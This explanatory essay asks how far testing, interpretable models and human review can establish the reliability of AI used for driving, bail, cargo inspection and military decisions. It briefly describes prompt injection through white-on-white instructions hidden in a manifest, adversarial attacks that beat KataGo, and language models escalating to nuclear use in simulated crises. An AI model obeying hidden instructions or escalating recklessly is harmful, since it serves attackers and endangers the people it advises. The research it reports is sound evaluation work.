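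On this view, an architecture's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The design of its guidance software was unchanged from the Ariane 4, and the evidence that the software was reliable came from its having worked on that rocket. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the format in which the software stored it.

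Test evidence also stops being valid when the system changes, which is a particular problem for machines that keep learning. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) warns that certification shows only that a weapon met its requirements at one time and under specified conditions. If the weapon then learns from the battlefield, it becomes an untested system, and an enemy can use camouflage or electronic interference to distort what it learns. None of the incidents in the article involved such a weapon. Developers can avoid the problem by stopping a system from learning before they certify it, though it may then fall behind as the enemy changes tactics.

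### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot reads n manifests and gets every one right. If it has the same chance p of failing on each, independently, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

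p ≈ 3/n.

What statisticians call the rule of three requires about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the chatbot fails at most once in a thousand manifests. Even then, a chatbot that fails exactly once in a thousand would pass all of them one time in twenty. If the testers allow for one failure, they need about 4,700 manifests. After 20 decisions about ships without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

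Showing through testing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running many copies at once doesn't help enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

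Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem by asking how long a system will keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion, after t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion without failure, unless the engineers had good reasons for confidence before testing began.

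Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record for a design method, such as a new AI architecture, would add little evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. If n products of a method have all met their targets, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which favors the method.

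The rule of three also assumes that tests are independent. If testers give a chatbot 300 manifests and have it read each one ten times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests would. Failures in the field also often cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. After allowing for the uneven spread of these events, they could not distinguish the trend in Waymo's rate from no change, although the rate had at first seemed to be falling by about 2% a month.

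### Why engineers can't easily shorten the tests

Fixing faults as they appear can make a system more reliable, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command-and-control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the program ran for an estimated average of 289 units between failures. After 130 failures, the total running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units. Common faults show up early, leaving rare ones that can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

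Engineers can also build several versions of a system and let them vote, but voting helps much less when the versions tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing in common can fail on the same one. A neural network and a symbolic program that check each other's reading of a manifest could fail together this way, since both may misread a smudged line. Using two architectures probably helps, but engineers have to measure how much, which is hard when joint failures are rare. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers would probably not see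 a joint failure in 100 years of testing.

Simulation looks more promising, especially for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure is over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles a single input a month. Simulation might therefore suit decisions about suspicious ships, which are rare, but 16 days of testing would use about 14 million realistic cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each one.

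Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the testers can trust the program that checks the answers. If that program is wrong once in a thousand cases, it can't support a claim of one failure in a million. And if the engineers who wrote the simulated manifests never thought of a particular kind of forgery, a billion tests without a failure would give no evidence that the system can catch it.

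### Waymo's driving record

Self-driving cars show how much real-world use it takes to measure rare failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the rule of three to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths no more often than that would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they released the cars.

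Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has since covered a similar distance by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
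|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 3. With so few crashes, luck could have improved Waymo's record, but the upper limit of a 95% confidence range for the expected number is still only about 8, roughly a seventh of the human figure.

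The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. If testers allowed for one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and outside researchers can download the data. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk ones, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The figures also leave out freeways and aren't adjusted for the time of day. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

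None of the five areas gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo said it was preparing to run cars without drivers in Denver, where it snows a lot. Its record so far would be weak evidence of how well the cars would drive in a Denver winter, however good their architecture may be.

The record also covers several years in which Waymo has changed its software, so strictly speaking it can't show how reliable the latest version is. It is better evidence of whether the company's way of building and releasing software tends to produce safe cars. The best justification for counting the older miles is Littlewood and Strigini's advice to make small changes to trusted designs, because a slightly altered version probably shares most of its predecessor's strengths.

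A driving record also tests more than software. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes. The one that was most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off, which even perfect driving software would not have prevented.

Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting its cars on public roads, where other people shared the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that allowing imperfect cars on the road may help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but that a bad crash could anger the public enough to stop the industry. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that society could set a less strict requirement for some systems early in their working lives. They thought people should make that choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating what the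 technical evidence can prove.

### Why decisions to board or strike have no such record

Suppose a navy uses AI to advise on 50 suspicious ships a year. The navy would need 60 years without a mistake to show that the system fails at most once in a thousand cases. By then, it would have replaced the system many times, and smugglers would have changed their methods.

Air strikes can be much more numerous. According to Homeland Security News Wire, US Central Command claimed that American forces, with help from AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. At that rate, a military could reach 3,000 cases in three days. But these cases would not be independent, because one outdated map could cause errors at many targets at once. Somebody would also have to establish what each building really was, often on enemy territory and after a bomb had destroyed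 it. Waymo's serious crashes are easier to verify because they leave an injured person, a damaged car and usually a police report.

A navy could collect more cases safely by running a system in the background while officers make the decisions, then comparing the system's advice with what the officers did. This would expose some obvious mistakes before anyone relied on the system. But for the many ships that nobody searches, the navy would learn only whether the system agreed with the officers. If a forged manifest led both to the same mistake, the navy would count their agreement as a success.

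### When an opponent chooses the cases

Even a large test record can mislead if an opponent chooses the next case. Suppose a document reader fails on one manifest in a million because a rare layout makes it skip a line. Three million tests on ordinary manifests without a failure would support a claim of that failure rate, and the claim would be true for ordinary ships. But a smuggler who discovers the layout will use it every time, so the reader will fail on all of his ships.

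If the smuggler has a copy of the reader and can try ten random layouts a second, he will find one that works in about 28 hours on average. If he used near misses to choose which layouts to try next, the search could be much faster.

Consistency can also help an attacker. If a system always misreads the same two types of document, a smuggler can use those types, knowing the trick will work.

### How a simple trick beat KataGo

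The clearest experiments on this problem come from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game could continue under the exact rules. KataGo therefore already has versions of two features that advocates of new architectures want: a neural network combined with symbolic search, and a perfect model of how each move changes the board.

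Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games with KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all the stones in it.

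More search did not remove the weakness. An improved version of the attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search visited possible positions 10 million times before each move. The team's Go expert also learned the attack and, without a computer's help, convincingly beat several superhuman programs. KataGo had learned by playing millions of games against itself, but presumably neither side had often tried this attack. Its results against strong ordinary players would not have revealed the problem.

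KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, the researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This seemed worth trying because a ring can stretch across much of the board.

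Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, an updated ring attack won 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. People can easily handle all of these positions.

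The defences did help. The later attacks won less often than the original, and Tseng and colleagues think the extra training made attacks harder and may have narrowed their range. The attackers also had a copy of KataGo to practise against, which a smuggler might not have. The experiments don't show that every architecture would fail, either. The transformer learned Go in much the same way as the network it replaced. A program with an explicit rule for checking whether a ring is in danger might resist this trick, though nobody knows whether a determined attacker would then find a different one.

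Still, an AI system should be easy to defend in Go, because the board is small, the rules never change, both players see everything, and developers can generate as many practice games as they want. If defenders struggled there, a navy has little reason to assume that a new architecture would protect its system from smugglers who can change their ships, documents and routes.

The experiments also suggest that testers should train or hire new attackers after the developers have finished their work, because blocking a known attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. If the new attackers fail, this shows only that people with their skills, tools and time didn't find a weakness. Testers can't calculate a failure rate from it, because they have no random sample of future attackers.

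### More abilities mean more to test

A more general system should encounter fewer unfamiliar situations. A model trained on manifests in many languages and descriptions of many smuggling methods is less likely to fail on an odd document than a classifier trained on one port's paperwork. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that broader models will handle unfamiliar cases better in general.

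The extra abilities also give testers much more to check. Suppose a narrow system reads 10 types of document in 5 languages, which makes 50 combinations. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand for each combination, testers need 3,000 clean results per combination, or 150,000 in total. A general assistant might perform 20 tasks on the same documents and have 5 software tools, each of which an analyst can switch on or off. That makes 32,000 combinations, and the same standard would require 96 million clean results.

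Testers could skip most of this work if success in one combination were good evidence about the others. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its expected traffic also gets evidence about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tests give no such assurance, because software can fail on a particular combination of events that isn't extreme. KataGo, for example, could defeat the best human players and still lose to a trick that an amateur would notice.

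Architecture can make a real difference to what testing can show. A customs rule that compares each item with an export-control list treats every item the same way, so engineers can inspect the rule once and focus their tests on how the system reads the items. A neural network may also apply a method consistently, but testers usually have to establish that from its results. Littlewood and Strigini urged engineers in 2011 to prefer designs that make evidence easier to collect. They contrasted nuclear protection systems, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, with the huge networks of software that manage air traffic.

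An agency could buy a general model and allow it to do only one job. The model would keep its broad knowledge, and testers would have fewer tasks to examine. This works best if separate software blocks the model from doing anything else, since an instruction to the model may not be enough. Pan and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in a document can steer an agent's reasoning and actions. A smuggler could hide such an instruction in a manifest by writing it in white text on a white background.

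### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for making high-stakes decisions with much simpler models that people can understand. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* objects to the common practice of using a complicated model and then building a second, simpler one to explain its decisions. If the second model matched the first in every case, nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

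Her best-known evidence comes from predicting whether defendants will be arrested again. Many American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules that does the same job. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
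- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences; or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin gives a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Many different models often fit noisy data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore argues that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of offences.

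The rule list is also far easier to test. It distinguishes three age groups, two sexes and three ranges of earlier offences, so an auditor can check its output for all 18 combinations in a few minutes. A defendant can point out that the court has miscounted his offences, whereas a typing error among more than 130 inputs to a secret formula might go unnoticed. Anyone can also see that the rules predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one who has never broken the law, and can object to using them.

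A model's predictions can be wrong even when we know exactly what it will predict. Both COMPAS and the rules were wrong about a third of the time. The comparison, which covers one prediction task in one county, therefore shows that a complicated model can be unnecessary, but not that a simple one is reliable enough to help decide whether someone goes to prison.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and language, where the raw data are pixels and words. No short list of rules about individual pixels can recognise a ship. Rudin and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, so users can see which beak or wing led to its answer. It was about as accurate as comparable networks without such explanations. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the network's measure of similarity can differ from human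 judgement. Even slight distortions from compressing an image could make it match parts that look different to people.

For cargo, an agency could build a hybrid in which a neural network extracts facts from the manifest and a short scoring rule replaces the solver. An officer could check those facts against the document and see why the ship scored highly. But the network's reading errors would still affect the score, and the system would miss any clue that didn't fit its fixed list of facts, such as an odd phrase in an email.

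Simple rules are also easier to evade once an opponent learns them. A smuggler can change a ship's route or invent a respectable buyer, whereas a defendant can't change his age. Littlewood and Strigini note a related tradeoff in military systems. Protection from an enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while guarding against a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs, so military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones.

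## How human decision-makers compare with machines

Neither proofs nor tests can rule out every failure, but people also fail, so a machine can be the better choice without being perfect. A navy that rejects an unreliable system still has to decide what to do about suspicious ships, so it needs to know whether its officers would do better. Waymo's cars still crash, and their record is impressive only because human drivers crash more often on similar roads.

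A fair comparison must also account for the harm each mistake does. Suppose an officer and a system each assess the same 1,000 ships. The officer makes 60 mistakes, of which 55 are false alarms and 5 are missed weapons shipments. The system makes 30 mistakes, of which 10 are false alarms and 20 are missed shipments. If a missed shipment is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the officer's mistakes are as bad as 105 false alarms and the system's are as bad as 210, so the navy should prefer the officer.

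### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the classic version of this comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person reaches a conclusion by thinking over the available information, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, also called mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information. For example, a parole board could discuss a prisoner's file and vote, or it could add up points for age, earlier offences and behaviour in prison. The two methods differ in how they combine the facts, not in who collects them, so an equation can use a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood.

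Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies comparing the two methods and found that the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while people were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

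People apply their own knowledge inconsistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted equations to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians, one for each clinician. The equations were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. Unlike the clinicians, they weighed each fact the same way in every case.

This evidence mostly concerns simple formulas, though people often use it to argue for AI in general. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so in that respect it is more like the clinicians than the formulas. The studies support using Rudin's short lists of rules more than they support using a language model.

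They also cover only health and human behaviour, and only questions whose answers somebody eventually learned.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data.

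However, people also see exceptions where there aren't any. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 200 errors are true exceptions that an expert can spot. The expert reverses the formula's prediction in those 20 cases, but also in 80 others that only look exceptional. The formula would have been right in about 65 of those 80. The expert therefore corrects 35 errors (the 20 true exceptions and 15 of the others) but introduces 65, and accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. To improve on the formula, the expert would have to reverse fewer than about 32 false exceptions.

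A more general system could account for some unusual facts, such as a broken leg, by itself. If the professor's medical record mentions a plaster cast, a language model can infer that he probably won't go to the cinema, even if no training example connected casts with cinemas. This is one of the better arguments for generality, since wars and emergencies involve many facts that nobody thought to include in a formula.

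But a general system can account for the professor's broken leg only if it has that information. If only a neighbour saw him fall, the neighbour will predict his evening better than any model. A general system may also share the expert's weakness and treat too many cases as exceptions. Meehl's studies can't settle this, because their formulas couldn't read a note about a plaster cast. Settling it would require testing a general model against a simple formula on a large set of cases, including both real exceptions and cases that only look like exceptions.

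### Judges and bail

The best-known comparison in criminal justice concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with the predictions of an algorithm trained for this task. Its main data covered about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The paper's definition of "crime" includes failing to return to court, which was the risk New York law required judges to consider.

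Researchers can't directly compare an algorithm's release decisions with judges' decisions, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, the records can't show whether it was right. The missing outcomes also aren't a random sample, because judges jailed the defendants who seemed dangerous.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 commit crimes. Strict judges release only 80, and 16 of them commit crimes. By jailing ten more people, the strict judges prevent two crimes. The researchers can then use the algorithm to choose ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. The records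 show what those ten did, because the lenient judges released them all. If six of them committed crimes, jailing the algorithm's ten would have prevented six crimes instead of two.

With this method, the researchers could estimate the effect of jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, but not the effect of releasing people whom every judge jailed. To estimate the full gain, they had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at released defendants with similar records. In one simulation of this kind, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Those estimates would be too high if judges often jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

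Another objection is that judges may have aims that the algorithm doesn't measure. A judge might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or might want to avoid jailing one racial group more than another. An algorithm that beat judges at preventing "crime" could therefore be solving an easier problem. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for both and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

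That is a strong answer for the aims they could measure. It doesn't cover a judge who accepts some extra risk so that a mother can stay with her children. The judge may have predicted the risk accurately and decided that the family mattered more, which is judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The gains also come from simulations in which the algorithm's ranking decides who goes to jail, so a court that only showed the ranking to its judges might gain much less.

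### Noise in people and in models

The bail study was possible only because similar defendants could get different decisions from different judges. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation noise. Their 2021 book, *Noise*, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, as when one sets a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700. One person's decisions can also be inconsistent, as when a judge treats similar defendants differently on different days.

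Unlike a simple formula, language models have this kind of noise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from security decisions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must choose how far to escalate. The models recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, added sentences that raised the pressure, and gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. They randomized the order of the options on every run.

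| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Full agreement across five runs is a demanding standard, since a model that chose its most common answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers on only 43% of them (0.845^5 ≈ 0.43). Such a model would give the same answer in at least four runs on about 83% of prompts, but the real figure was 67%. The models' answers are therefore fairly consistent on some crises and close to random on others, and a user who asks only once can't tell which kind of crisis it is.

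The choice of model also matters, as the choice of judge does for a defendant. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of each model's answers. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%.

Some of the variation may be sensible, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. But differences in doctrine can't justify a model giving different answers about the same country in the same crisis.

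The models give noisy advice on nuclear weapons, but whether they are noisier than people is unknown, because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare them with. They say that experts can disagree starkly about such questions, and they recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios. Measuring an expert's consistency would be harder than measuring a model's, because an expert who sees a crisis a second time remembers the first answer.

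Noise is easier to reduce in machines than in people. An agency can take a majority vote over several runs of a model, or replace the model with a formula where one exists. The risk is that everybody then relies on the same system. When a thousand judges make different mistakes, a defendant's fate depends partly on luck, but no single error affects every court. If all the courts used the same model, a mistake in it would affect every defendant of a certain kind.

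### Wargames with human experts

Researchers can use wargames to give people and machines the same security decisions, an idea older than language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but the use of nuclear weapons increased.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations that could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. Most of the models escalated, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Some models entered arms races, which in rare cases ended with nuclear weapons. The study showed that such behaviour was possible, but it used models that are now obsolete and had no human players.

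Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 human players who had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia. The players formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first move, each team set rules for firing and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the team had to respond to China's reaction. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had each model simulate whole teams of six, including their discussions.

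The players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were, if anything, less like the experts. These counts include every action for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a small one.

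Some of the differences favoured restraint, as all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to use the new weapon, though only to select targets automatically. GPT-3.5, which matched people on the most actions, was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically.

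In the simulated discussions, players rarely disagreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". The results didn't change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that used these models to predict the behavior of a particular group of officials would probably have been misled.

The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was much less accurate. They also told some teams that the weapon's crew was well trained and others that it was not. Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended. The sample may have been too small to show an effect, but the result gives little evidence that people weigh a machine's reliability carefully before they use it.

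These results don't show whether the models or the experts played better. The researchers designed the game so that no choice, including doing nothing, was the best one. They measured how closely the models resembled the experts, and a model could differ from the experts because it made wiser decisions.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

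On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only the side responsible was informed that it was an accident.

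At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. When a model threatened or launched a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules help explain these results. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose territory. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. The models may have launched nuclear strikes partly because they understood how to win.

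All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Claude never reached that level.

GPT-5.2's change in behaviour under deadlines is the most important result for reliability. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Testers who had seen only the games without deadlines might have certified it as cautious. Payne acknowledges that deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. He also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

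### What a simulated crisis can show

Simulations are good at exposing instability in a model's advice, even when the simulated crisis is unrealistic. Testers can see whether the advice changes when they add a deadline, reword the prompt or ask the same question again. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

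The rate at which models start simulated wars is much less informative, because it depends on the scoring, the available options and how the designers describe the crisis. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of their escalation scenarios, the models did so 19% of the time. Their alternatives, which a real adviser could have suggested from the start, usually combined the listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve.

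Payne contrasts his models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the fact that no state has used one in war since 1945. But no people played his game, so we don't know what human experts would have done in it. Unlike models or human players in a wargame, real leaders feared for their own lives and families. Payne also points out that the historical record may make human restraint look more dependable than it is, because there have been few nuclear crises and luck may have helped end some of them.

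### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a better test because it deals with politics and war, but the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that on average they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He later found that a small minority of people, whom he called superforecasters, did much better year after year.

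ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters and the general public. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. It uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Unlike in Rabanser and colleagues' version, lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 before the adjustment. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, which had already overtaken the public. If progress continued linearly, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range from the end of 2025 to early 2028.

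Newer models have replaced GPT-4.5, so the gap with superforecasters may already have closed. For an agency that doesn't employ superforecasters, it matters more that a model can do better than ordinary forecasters and answer thousands of questions a day.

Two features of the test favour the models. Some questions come from prediction markets, and some entries could see the market's current price, which already reflects the judgement of many people. The questions also need clear answers by a certain date, as in "Will these two countries sign a ceasefire by June?" Intelligence officers spend much of their time on questions that have no such answer, like "What does this general want?" A good forecasting record is some evidence of skill at those questions too, although nobody can measure how much.

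### Which parts of a decision have an answer

The evidence that machines outperform people is strongest where similar cases recur often and someone records the outcomes. Bail decisions meet these conditions fairly well, as do many of the diagnoses and prognoses studied in Meehl's tradition. Even there, the evidence applies only to the methods and tasks tested, so a different model would need its own comparison.

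For the Chinese ship, how officers compare with a chatbot depends on the part of the decision. It is easy to compare how well they read the cargo list. The navy could give both the same thousand manifests, whose contents it already knows, and count the mistakes each makes.

Predicting what is on board is harder because the navy, like the bail researchers, sees only some of the outcomes. It could get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of the ships that enter its own country's ports. This would show how often the officers and the system each miss something, though it would be expensive, and smugglers bound for other countries might behave differently.

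No such experiment could compare people and machines on whether to board the ship. If a boarding led to a battle with China, nobody could find out what would have happened if the ship had sailed on. A quiet week after leaving the ship alone wouldn't prove that decision right, because the parts might turn up in a weapon years later.

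## Whether a human check makes an unreliable system reliable

When an agency uses a machine to help make decisions, the machine usually makes a recommendation and a person approves or rejects it. The person is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, but this makes decisions more reliable only if the person catches more mistakes than they add.

Suppose a system reads 1,000 manifests and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. But the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct readings, which adds an average of 28.5 new errors. The total is 48.5, or 4.85%, so checking all 1,000 manifests barely lowers the error rate.

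| Reviewer | Errors missed | Errors added | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Catches 60%, overturns 3% of right answers | 20 | 28.5 | 4.85% |
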